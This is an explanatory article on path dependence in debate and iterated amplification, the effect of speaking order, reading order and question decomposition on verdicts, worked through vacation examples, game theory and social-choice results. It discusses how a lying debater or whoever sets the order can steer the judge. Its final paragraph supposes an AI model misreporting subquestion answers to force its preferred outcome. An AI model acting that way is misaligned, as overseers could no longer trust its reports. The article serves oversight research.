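# Path dependence in debate and amplification used as stand-ins for human reflection

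## What debate and amplification stand in for, and what path dependence means

Debate and iterated amplification are two proposals for supervising AI systems on questions that no person can judge well alone. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives those to copies of an AI system, and combines the answers. Researchers at OpenAI published both proposals in 2018. They hoped this help would lead a person to roughly the judgment that person would have reached alone after thinking for far longer than anyone can.

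Debate and amplification both require choices that have nothing to do with the question itself. In debate, the judge has to hear or read one debater first. In amplification, someone has to decide which smaller questions to ask. If the verdict changes with such choices, it is path dependent, and it is harder to say in what sense it is the judgment that long thought would have produced.

### The reflection nobody can carry out

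Developers often teach an AI system what people want by asking people to compare outputs and training on their replies, but these replies are an imperfect guide. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) defines human values roughly as whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection" and with allowance for differences between groups. It gives several reasons why direct answers need correcting. People have biases and tend to answer from fast intuition. They also lack knowledge, such as the details of medicine and law that may determine whether an injury amounts to malpractice. Some questions, such as how best to design a transit system, require more reasoning than one person can do. Others depend on how a particular community behaves, which its members may not report accurately.

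Irving and Askell nevertheless believe that a right answer exists in such cases, namely the one the person would give if someone had pointed out their biases and they had all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this endpoint reflective equilibrium. Idealized reflection is the careful thinking that leads there, and its outcome counts as what the person really judges or values. Irving and Askell concede that the notion may not be well defined for actual human beings.

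Nobody can do that much thinking, so a developer needs a stand-in for reflection, a practical procedure whose verdict takes the place of reflection's outcome. The verdicts affect more than the question being judged because they also serve as the training signal. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that a trained system can simply state its answer without a debate. If a quirk of the procedure pushed verdicts one way during training, the effect could therefore persist in the answers, with no transcript to show where it came from.

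### Debate on an everyday question

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Two agents see the question and give their answers. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The judge leans towards Bob at first because Bali sounds warmer. Alice answers that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so the judge now favors Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins.

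The judge changes their mind twice here, with good reason each time. The debate should end only when neither side could change the judge's mind again. If every new statement still swayed the judge at the end, whoever spoke last would win. Irving and colleagues say the method is not working in that case, and they suggest checking for this by asking for the judge's opinion at different points.

A debate is short because it leaves out nearly all of the full argument. The full case for Bali is a large tree of points and counterpoints about things such as beaches, prices and jet lag, and one debate follows a single line through it. Irving and Askell sketch a second line for the same question. Alice objects that Bali is too hot, Bob replies that the judge prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob wins the debate for Bali again by pointing out that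 it is January. They argue that the judge does not need to see both debates, because good debaters choose the line most likely to win, so the result of one path is evidence that the other paths would have ended the same way. Using debate as a stand-in for reflection depends heavily on that inference. If another path would have ended differently, the inference fails, and a judge who has seen only one debate cannot tell.

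### Amplification and its ideal limit

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced amplification, which can be applied to the same vacation question. To choose between Alaska and Bali, the person asks which place is nicer in January, what each trip would cost, and whether the travel papers will arrive in time. Copies of the current AI model answer these subquestions, and the person uses the answers to decide. The model then learns, by imitation, to give in one step the answer that the person reached with help. In the next round, the person can consult this better model and reach a better answer, which the model again learns to imitate. At first the model answers at random and the person does all the useful work, but later the person mostly coordinates the copies.

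The experiments in that paper used a hand-written algorithm instead of a person to split five kinds of computational problem, such as finding the shortest route through a network. Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can split up real questions. Their worked example of a real question is a comparison of two designs for a public transit system. Someone can divide it into usefulness, cost and risk, and divide each of those further, but combining the answers takes value judgments about how to compare one benefit with another and which risks to accept. They also note that a decomposition can be used to define the task where no outside measure of quality exists. The choice of decomposition then matters a good deal, because if two sensible ways of splitting the transit question favour different designs, there may be no other standard for choosing between them.

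Harth (2020), in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, illustrates the process with a person named Hannah. The first model imitates her. It is slightly worse than she is but far faster, so giving her access to it is like giving her many copies of herself. A second model imitates Hannah working with those copies, and so on. If every imitation were perfect, the result would behave like Hannah consulting copies of herself, who consult further copies, without end. This idealized limit is called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". Real training falls short of it. For example, Harth notes that HCH could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, which no trained model could do.

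HCH is attractive as a precise substitute for idealized reflection, but it replaces one person thinking for a very long time with a great many copies who each think briefly. Even perfect imitation would not remove path dependence, because Hannah still has to choose what to ask and reads one reply before another.

### Three places where the path comes in

The path is the set of choices about order, turns and decomposition that takes a procedure from a question to a verdict. Path dependence means that a different path can change the verdict even when the question, the judge and the available facts stay the same.

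Presentation order is the order in which a judge reads existing arguments, and an experimenter can vary it without changing their wording. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had a model write debates on 100 pairs of opposing statements, then swapped the order of the two sides' arguments within each round, which gave 200 debates to judge.

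Speaking order is the order in which the debaters produce their arguments, and it can change what they say. In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument from the same round before writing. In a simultaneous debate, neither debater does. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe the worry that sequential debate may favor the second speaker, who can rebut the first speaker's final argument without facing a rebuttal. Simultaneous debate removes this possible advantage, but presentation order remains because the judge must still read one side first. The human debaters in Michael and colleagues' *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) combined the two forms by writing their opening statements simultaneously and then taking turns. Speaking order also matters when several models discuss a question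 in sequence with no separate judge. In *When Order Matters* (2026), groups whose strongest model spoke last were less accurate than groups where it spoke first.

Reversing the speakers and having them argue afresh changes both the order in which they speak and the order in which the judge reads their arguments. Kenton and colleagues generated new debates for their reversed condition, so a changed verdict could come from the reading order, from what the debaters said, or from chance differences in the writing.

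A decomposition splits a question into subquestions and includes a rule for combining the answers. Suppose the vacationer asks which destination has better weather, which has more to do, and which is easier to reach, then goes with the majority. Bali wins on the first two, so they choose Bali. Now suppose they ask which place they would enjoy more once there, which flight is shorter, and which trip needs less paperwork. Bali wins only on the first and loses two to one. The vacationer's opinions of the two places haven't changed, but the second split counts the journey twice and combines weather and activities into one question.

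### What path dependence is not

A judge who drops Alaska on learning that it is January has responded to new information, which is what debate is for. Carro and colleagues measured this kind of shift by asking people for an opinion before and after they read a debate, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Finding path dependence requires comparing two routes through the same material. Speaking order complicates the comparison, because one order may bring out the passport problem while the other does not. The judge may then respond correctly to each transcript and yet reach opposite verdicts. The procedure as a whole is still path dependent, because the debaters had the same facts to draw on both times and only the speaking order differed. Whether this kind of dependence always counts against a verdict is disputed.

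Plain error is different from path dependence. A judge who wrongly believes that passports always take six months will choose Alaska in either order, so the verdict will be stable but wrong. Agreement across paths therefore does not show that an answer is correct. If a question has one right answer, though, opposite verdicts show that at least one of them is wrong.

Rerun noise is the share of verdicts that change when the same path is run again. It arises in language models because they produce different outputs from identical inputs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a rate of about 14% for two model judges. The verdict never changed on many questions and was close to a coin toss on others. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run unchanged, at the setting meant to minimise randomness. The overall score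 moved by about one point, but the result (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled. Rerun noise is harder to measure in human judges because people remember what they decided. An experimenter usually has to ask different people, and the noise then includes differences between them.

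### Measuring it

The flip rate is the share of questions whose verdict changes when only the path changes. Researchers can measure it directly by running every question along both paths and counting the changed verdicts. Many studies report only accuracy in each order, which puts only loose bounds on the flip rate.

Take a verdict with two possible answers, one of them correct. Let a be the accuracy in one order, b the accuracy in the other, and c the share of questions that come out right in both. Then a − c are right only in the first order and b − c only in the second, and the flip rate is their sum, a + b − 2c. The overlap c can be no larger than the smaller of a and b. It can be no smaller than zero, and no smaller than a + b − 1, since otherwise the questions right in at least one order would exceed the total. Putting these limits in gives

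|a − b| ≤ flip rate ≤ the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b.

With accuracies of 80% and 50%, anywhere from 30% to 70% of the verdicts flip. The two extremes look like this for 100 questions:

| | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 50 | 30 |
| Right only in the first order | 30 | 50 |
| Right only in the second order | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong in both orders | 20 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 30% | 70% |
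| Average accuracy | 65% | 65% |

A study that balances the two orders and averages the accuracy would report 65% in both cases. It would also report 65% for a judge with 65% accuracy in each order and no flips. Balancing is a sensible way to compare debate with other methods, but averaging removes the order effect from the result.

The range can be even wider with real figures. Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that human judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the same questions had been judged in both orders at those rates, between 22% and 96% of the verdicts would have flipped. Direct counts of flipped verdicts are more informative. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), reversing the order of the parties in legal cases changed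 which party won in 11% to 58% of trials, almost always substantially more than the variation when the models saw no arguments.

That last comparison is needed because a raw flip rate includes rerun noise. Yorke measures how often verdicts change between two versions of the judge's instructions, then subtracts the average rerun noise of the two. The same subtraction works for order. In the 80% and 50% example, if rerunning either order changes 10% of verdicts, at least 20 points of the flip rate are due to order. Each path needs its own rerun, because the noise in Yorke's data ranged from 2.0% to 21.2% depending on the instructions.

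Subtracting same-order disagreement from different-order disagreement tends to understate path dependence. For example, a judge might pick Bali 90% of the time when Bali's case comes first and 60% of the time when it comes second. Two runs in different orders then disagree 42% of the time. Two runs in the same order disagree 18% or 48% of the time, depending on the order, which averages 33%. The subtraction gives 9 percentage points, even though order changes the chance of a Bali verdict by 30. When runs are independent and there are two possible verdicts, the result is always the square of the change in probability, averaged over the questions, so a noisy judge can look less path dependent than it is.

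A judge can give nearly the same verdict on every rerun and still give whichever answer the path favours. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) contrast two judges that each choose candidate A half the time. One tosses a coin on every prompt, while the other's verdict depends entirely on the prompt's wording. When the researchers lowered the randomness setting of a Qwen model, its repeated verdicts became far more consistent, but its estimated dependence on wording rose nearly fivefold. This result concerns wording rather than order, but consistent reruns don't rule out dependence on order either.

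### Who chooses the path

The same flip rate can be harmless or serious depending on how the path is chosen. An experimenter may choose it at random, as Kenton and colleagues did when they randomised whether the correct answer came first. Accuracy in the running example then averages 65%, whatever the flip rate. A rule may instead fix the path. Michael and colleagues, for example, always had debater A speak before debater B after the opening statements. If a rule always used the weaker order in the running example, accuracy would be 50%, and repeating the experiment under that rule would never show that the other order is 30 points more accurate.

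Someone who chooses the order, knows how each order will turn out, and wants the wrong answer can get it whenever at least one order produces it. Accuracy then falls below the 65% average by half the flip rate, to 50% if 30% of verdicts flip and to 30% if 70% do. Someone who wants the right answer can raise accuracy by the same amount. Debate gives some of this power to interested parties by design, because the debaters decide which line of argument to pursue. In amplification, whoever picks the subquestions has this power, and Christiano and colleagues expect that a sufficiently capable model might eventually take over that job.

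## Theory: when the order of turns changes who wins a debate

The original theory of debate gives some reason to expect that order will not matter. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, enough turns, and a judge designed for the question, the debater with the correct answer can always win, even on questions far beyond the judge's ability. When one of these conditions is missing, the speaking order alone can decide the winner.

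### The debate game

The formal model has the same rules as Alice and Bob's vacation debate. It is zero-sum, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses. Play is optimal when each agent always makes the statement that is best for it, assuming the other will do the same for the rest of the debate.

To find out which questions such a game can settle, Irving and colleagues considered yes-or-no questions and replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H. The debaters can have unlimited computing power, but H must run in polynomial time, so its number of steps can grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube.

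Suppose Alice argues for yes, Bob argues for no, and each speaks once. Alice says x, Bob replies y, and H(q, x, y) equals 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question q. Alice can force a win exactly when

there is an x such that, for all y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

A longer debate adds more alternations of the form "there is a statement by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is a further statement by Alice", and so on. With no debate, the judge can settle only what it can work out alone. A single statement from Alice lets it also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. One example is which player wins from a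 given position in Go with a turn limit.

The proof is short because computer scientists already knew how to rewrite any PSPACE question as a chain of "there is" and "for all" conditions with an easy check at the end. The debate follows that chain. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) traces the idea to much older work on alternating Turing machines, a theoretical model of computers.

Irving and colleagues give the example of counting prime numbers. In a small case, Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. Asked to split her total, she says there are four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice splits it into one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the count for 13 to 16. She then claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob challenges 15–16, Alice says 15 is prime, and the judge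 finds that it is 3 × 5. Apart from that, the judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up. If her total is false, at least one half is always false and Bob can challenge it, while if her total is true, she can answer every challenge truthfully. For primes up to a billion, the same debate needs only about 30 halvings.

### Why the honest side can win from either seat

In any such game, exactly one debater has a winning strategy. If Alice has no statement that beats every reply, then Bob has a winning reply to each of her statements. The same reasoning works for longer debates, because negating the whole chain of "there is" and "for all" claims swaps one for the other throughout. The honest debater therefore wins whichever answer is correct. That is Alice if the answer is yes, even though she has to commit first, and Bob if it is no, even though he doesn't get to open.

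Bob can open if the debate has one more turn, because he can make a statement that the judge ignores and the original debate can follow. The extra turn makes no difference to the theorem when the number of turns can grow with the question, but it can matter in a short debate. "There is a key that opens every lock" is a much stronger claim than "for every lock there is a key", and the only difference is whether the key or the lock is chosen first. Most computer scientists believe, without a proof, that two-turn debates opened by the yes side can settle a different set of questions from those opened by the no side.

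The theorem also lets its user choose the judge to fit both the question and the speaking order, but a developer who relies on human judges has to take them more or less as given. The proof does not imply that a particular judge will reach the same verdict after the debaters swap places.

Perfect play is also a demanding assumption, because Bob may have to do the whole count himself to know which half of Alice's count is false. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the assumption by requiring an honest strategy that succeeds against any opponent and that a debater with limited computing power can carry out. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, that result covers a narrower class of problems, and later theorems about splitting claims widen that class again.

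The number of turns matters because it determines what the judge has to decide. If the debate about a billion numbers stopped after two halvings, the judge would have to settle a dispute over how many primes there are among 250 million numbers, and could only guess.

With enough turns, the judge needs to read very little of the transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) defines a measure of how many bits of it a judge must read to decide correctly. Nobody can currently prove that any problem solvable in polynomial time needs more than about log n + 6 bits, where n is the length of the input. For an input of a million bits, that is about 26. Because the judge reads so little, one mistaken judgment can decide the debate. If the judge in the small example believed that 15 was prime, Alice could win with her false total of seven, because all her other counts would be true and every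 useful challenge would end at 15.

### When whoever commits first loses

A much smaller game shows how order comes back. Suppose Alaska really is the better choice for the vacationer from the earlier example. Alice defends it, Bob defends Bali, and each has room for one statement. Alice can argue that Alaska is cheaper or that it is easier to reach. Bob has a misleading rebuttal to each argument, but it works only against the argument it addresses. Alice's chance of winning is then:

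| | Bob disputes the price | Bob disputes the journey |
|---|---|---|
| Alice argues from price | 0 | 1 |
| Alice argues from the journey | 1 | 0 |

If Alice speaks first, Bob sees her argument and gives the matching rebuttal, so she always loses. If Bob speaks first, he has to guess which argument to rebut, and Alice wins by using the other one. If both write at once, each does best by choosing at random with equal chances, and Alice wins half the time. She can't improve on that by favoring one argument. If she argued from price 70% of the time, Bob could always dispute the price and she would win only 30% of the time.

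With the same facts and the same judge, every verdict flips when the speaking order changes. Having the debaters speak simultaneously removes the order, but the verdict is then no better than a coin toss. Two simultaneous debates on this question would disagree half the time, so random variation between runs replaces the path dependence.

The general rule behind this example is the max-min inequality. Let f(x, y) be Alice's chance of winning when she says x and Bob says y. If she speaks first, she picks the statement whose worst outcome is best for her. If she speaks second, Bob picks the statement that leaves her best reply as weak as possible. The two results always satisfy

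max over x of min over y of f(x, y) ≤ min over y of max over x of f(x, y).

For any statement x by Alice and any statement y by Bob, Alice's worst outcome with x can't be better than her outcome f(x, y), which can't be better than her best outcome against y. Speaking second therefore never hurts a debater who plays perfectly, as long as the judge's verdict depends on what the debaters said and not on when they said it. If judges gave extra weight to whatever they heard first, speaking first could be better.

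The two sides are equal when the game has a saddle point, a pair of statements that neither debater would want to change after seeing the other's. An honest argument with no effective rebuttal creates one, because it wins whether its debater speaks first or second. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the sides are also equal in every finite game of this kind if players can choose at random and care about their average result. His theorem gives the simultaneous debate its value of one half, but choosing at random doesn't help Alice in a sequential debate, because Bob reads the argument she chose before he replies.

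The second speaker's advantage also appeared in an experiment by Irving and colleagues. Two agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, a neural network that saw nothing else of the image. One agent argued for the true digit and the other tried to make the judge choose a false one. The honest agent won more often when it moved second:

| Pixels revealed | Did the liar name a digit in advance? | Honest agent first | Honest agent second |
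|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% |
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% |

Irving and colleagues explain that an agent with a winning strategy for moving first can use the same strategy when moving second, by ignoring the opponent's latest move. Under perfect play, the honest agent therefore wins every image moving second that it wins moving first. All the flips go in one direction, so the flip rate is the gap between the two columns. It is about 3% when the liar had to name a digit in advance and 14% to 17% otherwise, though these are estimates because the agents used a search method that only approximates perfect play. Without the commitment, a liar who moved last could see almost all the revealed pixels before choosing which false digit to aim for.

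### What more turns can repair

Suppose Alice gets an extra turn in the vacation game to answer Bob's rebuttal. If she can show that his claim about prices is misleading, and he has no further answer, she wins whether she speaks first or second. If Bob has an effective answer to that and gets to make it, she still loses. An extra turn fixes the problem only when it brings the debate to something the judge can assess correctly.

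*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies how many turns are enough in a simple model called feature debate. A list of features describes the world, and the correct answer is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on those features. Each argument truthfully reveals one feature, and each debater makes N arguments. The judge then forms the best estimate of the answer from the revealed features. One debater wants a high estimate and the other wants a low one.

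If the answer depends on no more than N features, either debater can reveal them all without help, so both speaking orders lead to the truth. If it depends on N + 1 features, the judge's error can be as large as possible. Suppose a claim is true only if N + 1 conditions all hold, they do all hold, and the judge considers each extremely unlikely. The honest debater can show only N of them and the opponent will not reveal the last one, so the judge rejects the true claim whoever speaks first.

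Reversing the order of turns can still reveal some failures. Suppose the final estimate is 0.3 when the debater who wants a low number speaks last and 0.7 when the debater who wants a high number does. Kovařík and Carey show that, if the speaking order is random, the debaters can then give any answer from 0.3 to 0.7 without hurting their expected score. Whatever the true answer is, at least one answer in that range is wrong by 0.2 or more. They conclude that a debate is probably far from favoring the truth if reversing the order changes the debaters' scores a lot. A small change is not equally strong evidence that a debate favors the truth, as the rejected claim above shows.

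In the extreme case, the last speaker always wins. For example, debaters might argue about whether an odd number of ten switches are on. All ten are on, but the judge begins almost certain that each one is off. Each debater can reveal three switches. Each revealed switch reverses the judge's confident opinion, because the judge still expects the remaining switches to be off. The last speaker can reveal another switch or, if the judge already agrees, mention something irrelevant. Kovařík and Carey constructed debates like this to model a judge who always sides with the latest speaker, a failure that Irving and colleagues had warned about.

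### The last word

Sequential debate gives the second speaker a further advantage over several rounds. In a three-round debate, the second speaker can respond to all three of the opponent's speeches, but the first speaker can respond to only two, because the second speaker's final speech ends the debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*. They also measured a bias toward the second speaker when a language model was the judge.

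The unanswered last speech matters most when false or misleading claims take effort to rebut. In one of Kovařík and Carey's examples, a debater reveals a fact that appears fatal to the opponent's case but that a second fact cancels out. If this happens mid-debate, the opponent uses a turn to reveal the second fact, but if it happens in the last speech, the judge never learns the second fact and the debater can win.

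Irving and colleagues suggested three ways to deal with the asymmetry, one of which is to have the debaters write simultaneously. Each debater then gets two chances to respond in a three-round debate. Both closing speeches go unanswered, so each side can end with a claim that the other would have rebutted. Irving and colleagues also warn that this version may be noisier and harder for the agents to learn.

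The debaters could instead hold two debates, each speaking first in one of them, and the judge could decide who did better overall, but the judge would have twice as much to read. In the two-by-two vacation game, Alice and Bob would each win one debate, and the judge would have no basis for choosing.

Kovařík and Carey also considered a handicap like the 6.5 points that the second player receives in Go, which would require judges to give graded scores. A handicap can make the first and second debaters win equally often across many questions, but it can't show which debater was right on any one of them. Choosing the order at random has the same limit. Kovařík and Carey think these methods can easily remove the unfairness, and they treat the size of the advantage mainly as a warning sign.

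### A judge for whom reading order cannot matter

The disadvantage of speaking first doesn't depend on any weakness in how the judge reads. An ideal Bayesian judge, who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, gives the same verdict on fixed evidence in any order. Suppose the judge initially thinks that Alaska and Bali are equally likely to be the better choice, so the odds are 1. One piece of evidence is three times as likely to turn up if Alaska is better, and another is half as likely. These numbers are likelihood ratios, and the judge multiplies the odds by each of them:

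1 × 3 × ½ = 1 × ½ × 3 = 1.5.

After seeing both pieces of evidence, the judge puts the probability that Alaska is better at 60% in either order. After only the first piece, the probability is 75% in one order and 33% in the other.

Order also makes no difference to an ideal Bayesian judge's verdict when pieces of evidence overlap. If two travelers on the same trip both praise the Alaskan scenery, the judge should give less weight to whichever report comes later, since it adds little to the earlier one. The total weight is the same in either order because it depends only on how likely the two reports are together. Order can carry information if debaters choose it, for example by putting their best arguments first, but not if an experimenter swaps finished arguments at random. If a random swap changes the verdict by more than rerunning the debate in the same order does, the judge has departed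 from the Bayesian ideal, as real people do in experiments.

### Speakers who choose the evidence

The judge in the switches example updates correctly on every switch, but the last speaker still wins. Speaking order affects the outcome because it changes which switches the debaters reveal. The same switches presented in a different order would lead this judge to the same verdict. The judge's only simplification is to treat the evidence as if the debaters had not selected it.

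Speaking order doesn't matter if each argument is independent evidence. Each argument then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed factor, whatever else the judge has heard, so each debater uses their strongest arguments. Kovařík and Carey prove that both orders give the same result in this case. In the two-by-two game, by contrast, a rebuttal was worthless unless it matched the argument it followed.

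A debate over independent evidence can still be too short. Suppose Alice has three arguments for Alaska that multiply the odds by 4, 3 and 3, while Bob has two for Bali that divide them by 8 and 2. With one argument each, the odds for Alaska are 4/8, or 0.5. With two each, they are 12/16, or 0.75. They favor Alaska only when Alice can use all three arguments, which brings them to 36/16, or 2.25. Speaking order doesn't change the verdict at any length, but the two shorter debates favor Bali.

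Economists have studied similar games in which informed senders try to influence a rational listener. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) includes a case with two senders who both want the listener's estimate to be high. When one reports publicly before the other, how much the later sender discloses depends on the earlier message, and it may be more or less than if they were the listener's only source. The listener does better with both senders than with the earlier one alone, but whether sequential reporting is better than simultaneous reporting depends on the case. *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders* (2022) finds that order also matters when senders with partial information commit in turn to what they will reveal.

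Senders with directly opposed interests are closer to debaters. In *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020), such senders simultaneously choose tests whose results the listener will see. The listener typically learns the whole truth, because either sender can reveal everything and will do so rather than accept a worse result. When the senders move one after another instead, this outcome is guaranteed for a smaller range of preferences. The argument requires senders who can run any test and a listener who understands how they chose the tests. If the senders have only a very limited set of tests, competition can reduce what the listener learns.

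Sequential debate can be the better format when the listener has limited attention. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) treated the rules of debate as something a listener can design to get information from two informed opponents. In their example, the right decision depends on five aspects of a problem, but the listener can hear only two arguments. The best rule has the debaters speak in turn. The listener can then learn from the second debater's choice of counterargument as well as its content, by considering why that debater passed over others that would have answered the first more directly.

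## Theory: when different decompositions give different answers

The path includes how the question is split as well as the order of turns. In HCH, the ideal limit of amplification, the human decides how to split it.

### HCH as a recursion

*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a person with a machine that answers any question exactly as that person would answer it with the machine's help. Paul Christiano, who proposed amplification, called HCH his best way so far of precisely specifying "a human's enlightened judgment", but added that it had plenty of problems.

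For Hannah, the person in the earlier example, the definition comes to

HCH(Q) = C(HCH(q₁), …, HCH(qₖ)).

Here q₁ to qₖ are the subquestions Hannah would ask about Q, and C is the way she would combine the replies. If she would ask nothing, HCH(Q) is the answer she would give on her own. The equation describes only the one path she would take, so it doesn't show whether other subquestions would have led her to the same answer.

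The equation may not settle the answer even on the path she does take. Suppose Hannah handles "Is Alaska better than Bali?" by putting the same question to the machine and repeating its reply. Then both "yes" and "no" satisfy the equation. A commenter on the post suggested a stranger solution, a "universal answer" that brainwashes anyone who reads it into giving the same answer. In reply, paulfchristiano agreed that HCH has a class of solutions unless every chain of questions ends, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones. Another commenter proposed letting Hannah ask only questions that are smaller than the one she is answering. HCH then has exactly one answer for each way of choosing how to split the questions.

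A single tree can require many choices about how to split questions. The same discussion includes an example with ten levels, in which each copy of the human thinks for one day and may ask ten questions of the level below. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, though he thought it hard to know and said most people were less optimistic. The full tree contains about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. About 111 million of the copies must decide how to split a question, and each sees only its own part of the problem.

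The hope behind this scheme, which Harth calls the Factored Cognition Hypothesis, is that every question splits into easier questions whose answers determine the answer to the original. The hypothesis requires only one such split per question, so it could be true even if Hannah were not clever enough to find that split, a difficulty Harth gives as a motivation for debate. It could also be true if she found several other splits that looked just as good but led to different answers.

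### When every path agrees

Let A(Q) be the answer Hannah gives to Q directly. Splitting Q makes no difference to the answer if

A(Q) = C(A(q₁), …, A(qₖ)).

If this holds for every question in the tree and every split Hannah might choose, all paths give the same answer. The copies at the bottom answer directly. One level up, the combined answers equal the direct answers to those questions, so the next level receives the same inputs as if they had been answered directly, and so on to the top. The condition is also necessary if Hannah is always free to answer directly, because where it fails, she can get one answer by answering directly and another by splitting the question once.

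However, Hannah would not want the condition to hold for her present opinions. Suppose she thinks a trip to Bali fits her budget of $2,000. She then asks about the flight ($900), the hotel ($1,100) and food ($400), and finds that the trip would cost $2,400. The direct and decomposed answers disagree because splitting the question corrected her mistake. If they never disagreed, amplification could only tell Hannah what she already thought.

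Amplification needs only the weaker condition that different splits lead to the same answer, even if that answer contradicts Hannah's first opinion. This happens if each question has a single right answer, V(Q), that every split she might choose preserves, so that V(Q) = C(V(q₁), …, V(qₖ)), and if the copies at the bottom of the tree answer correctly. The question of what a trip costs has a right answer of this kind, but it is less obvious that the question of which of two vacations is better has one.

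### Majorities that contradict themselves

The condition can fail even when everyone involved reasons perfectly. Suppose a developer wants to reduce random error by putting each question to three answerers and taking the majority view. The vacationer can go to Bali only if the passport will arrive in time (P) and the trip fits the budget (Q). The answerers think as follows:

| | P | Q | P and Q |
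|---|---|---|---|
| Answerer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answerer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Answerer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the developer asks whether both conditions hold, the answer is no by two votes to one, but asking about each condition separately and combining the majority answers gives yes. This happens even though each answerer is consistent and the combining rule is plain logic. Legal scholars found this problem in courts with several judges and named it the doctrinal paradox, also known as the discursive dilemma.

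Adding answerers doesn't help. If 60% of a large group accept P, 60% accept Q, and the two opinions are unrelated, only 36% accept both. The split gives the right answer if both conditions hold, and the direct vote does if the majority is wrong about one of them, but we can't tell from the votes alone which is true.

*A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) gives a general theory of such cases. In List's model, an agent (a person or a group) starts with a leaning on each of several logically connected propositions and considers them one at a time. The agent follows its leaning unless its earlier decisions already imply an answer, which it then accepts.

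The three answerers, taken as a group, can end up in three different places under this rule:

- If they consider P, then Q, they accept both, and must then accept "P and Q".
- If they consider "P and Q" first, they reject it. If P comes next, they accept it and must then reject Q.
- If they reject "P and Q" and then consider Q, they accept Q and must reject P.

List proves that an agent, even a single person, can accept a proposition on one path and its negation on another if and only if the agent's initial leanings cannot all be true. In one of his examples, someone is inclined to believe that young people should be free to choose what they do after school, and that compulsory national service would therefore be unjustified. The same person is also inclined to believe that national service reduces youth crime, and that this would justify it. Valid reasoning leads this person to reject national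 service if the questions start with freedom, and to accept it if they start with crime.

A person with fully consistent leanings would avoid contradictory outcomes of this kind. List leaves open the empirical question of how often people are that consistent. Groups have a harder problem, because majority views can be inconsistent even when every member's views are consistent. List uses an earlier result of his with the philosopher Philip Pettit to show that replacing majority voting doesn't solve this. No rule for counting the votes on each proposition can always avoid path dependence if it counts everyone equally, allows them any consistent views, and leads to a decision on every proposition.

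One solution List discusses is to let a single person's views decide everything. HCH does something like this, since every copy is Hannah. This helps only to the extent that Hannah's leanings are consistent with each other. The copies acting on those leanings also cannot check their answers against each other's.

### Whoever picks the split picks the answer

In another of List's examples, three ministers vote on spending and taxes. Each wants to increase spending on a different two of education, health and defense, so each increase has two votes out of three. All three ministers oppose a tax increase, but they agree that increasing spending in all three areas would require one. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the tax increase, approve more money for education and health, and then have to turn down more money for defense. If they vote on taxes last, they have already approved all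 three spending increases, so they must accept a tax increase they all oppose.

A chair who knew the ministers' views could therefore choose the outcome by choosing the order. *A model of path-dependence in decisions over multiple propositions* (2004), the journal version of List's paper, presents this vulnerability to strategic agenda setting as one of its main results. Someone who chooses how to split a question has the same power. In the passport example, someone who wants the vacationer to choose Bali should ask about the two conditions separately, and someone who prefers Alaska should ask about both at once.

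Fixing the order in advance takes away the chair's power, but List shows that the conditions that produce path dependence may also give voters an incentive to misstate their views. Suppose the developer always asks about P and Q separately. Answerer 2 believes P but not Q, and so believes that Bali is impossible, yet the procedure's final answer will be that it is possible. If Answerer 2 falsely answers no to P, the majority rejects P and the final answer becomes the one Answerer 2 thinks is right. An AI model that answered subquestions and preferred a particular final answer could do the same.

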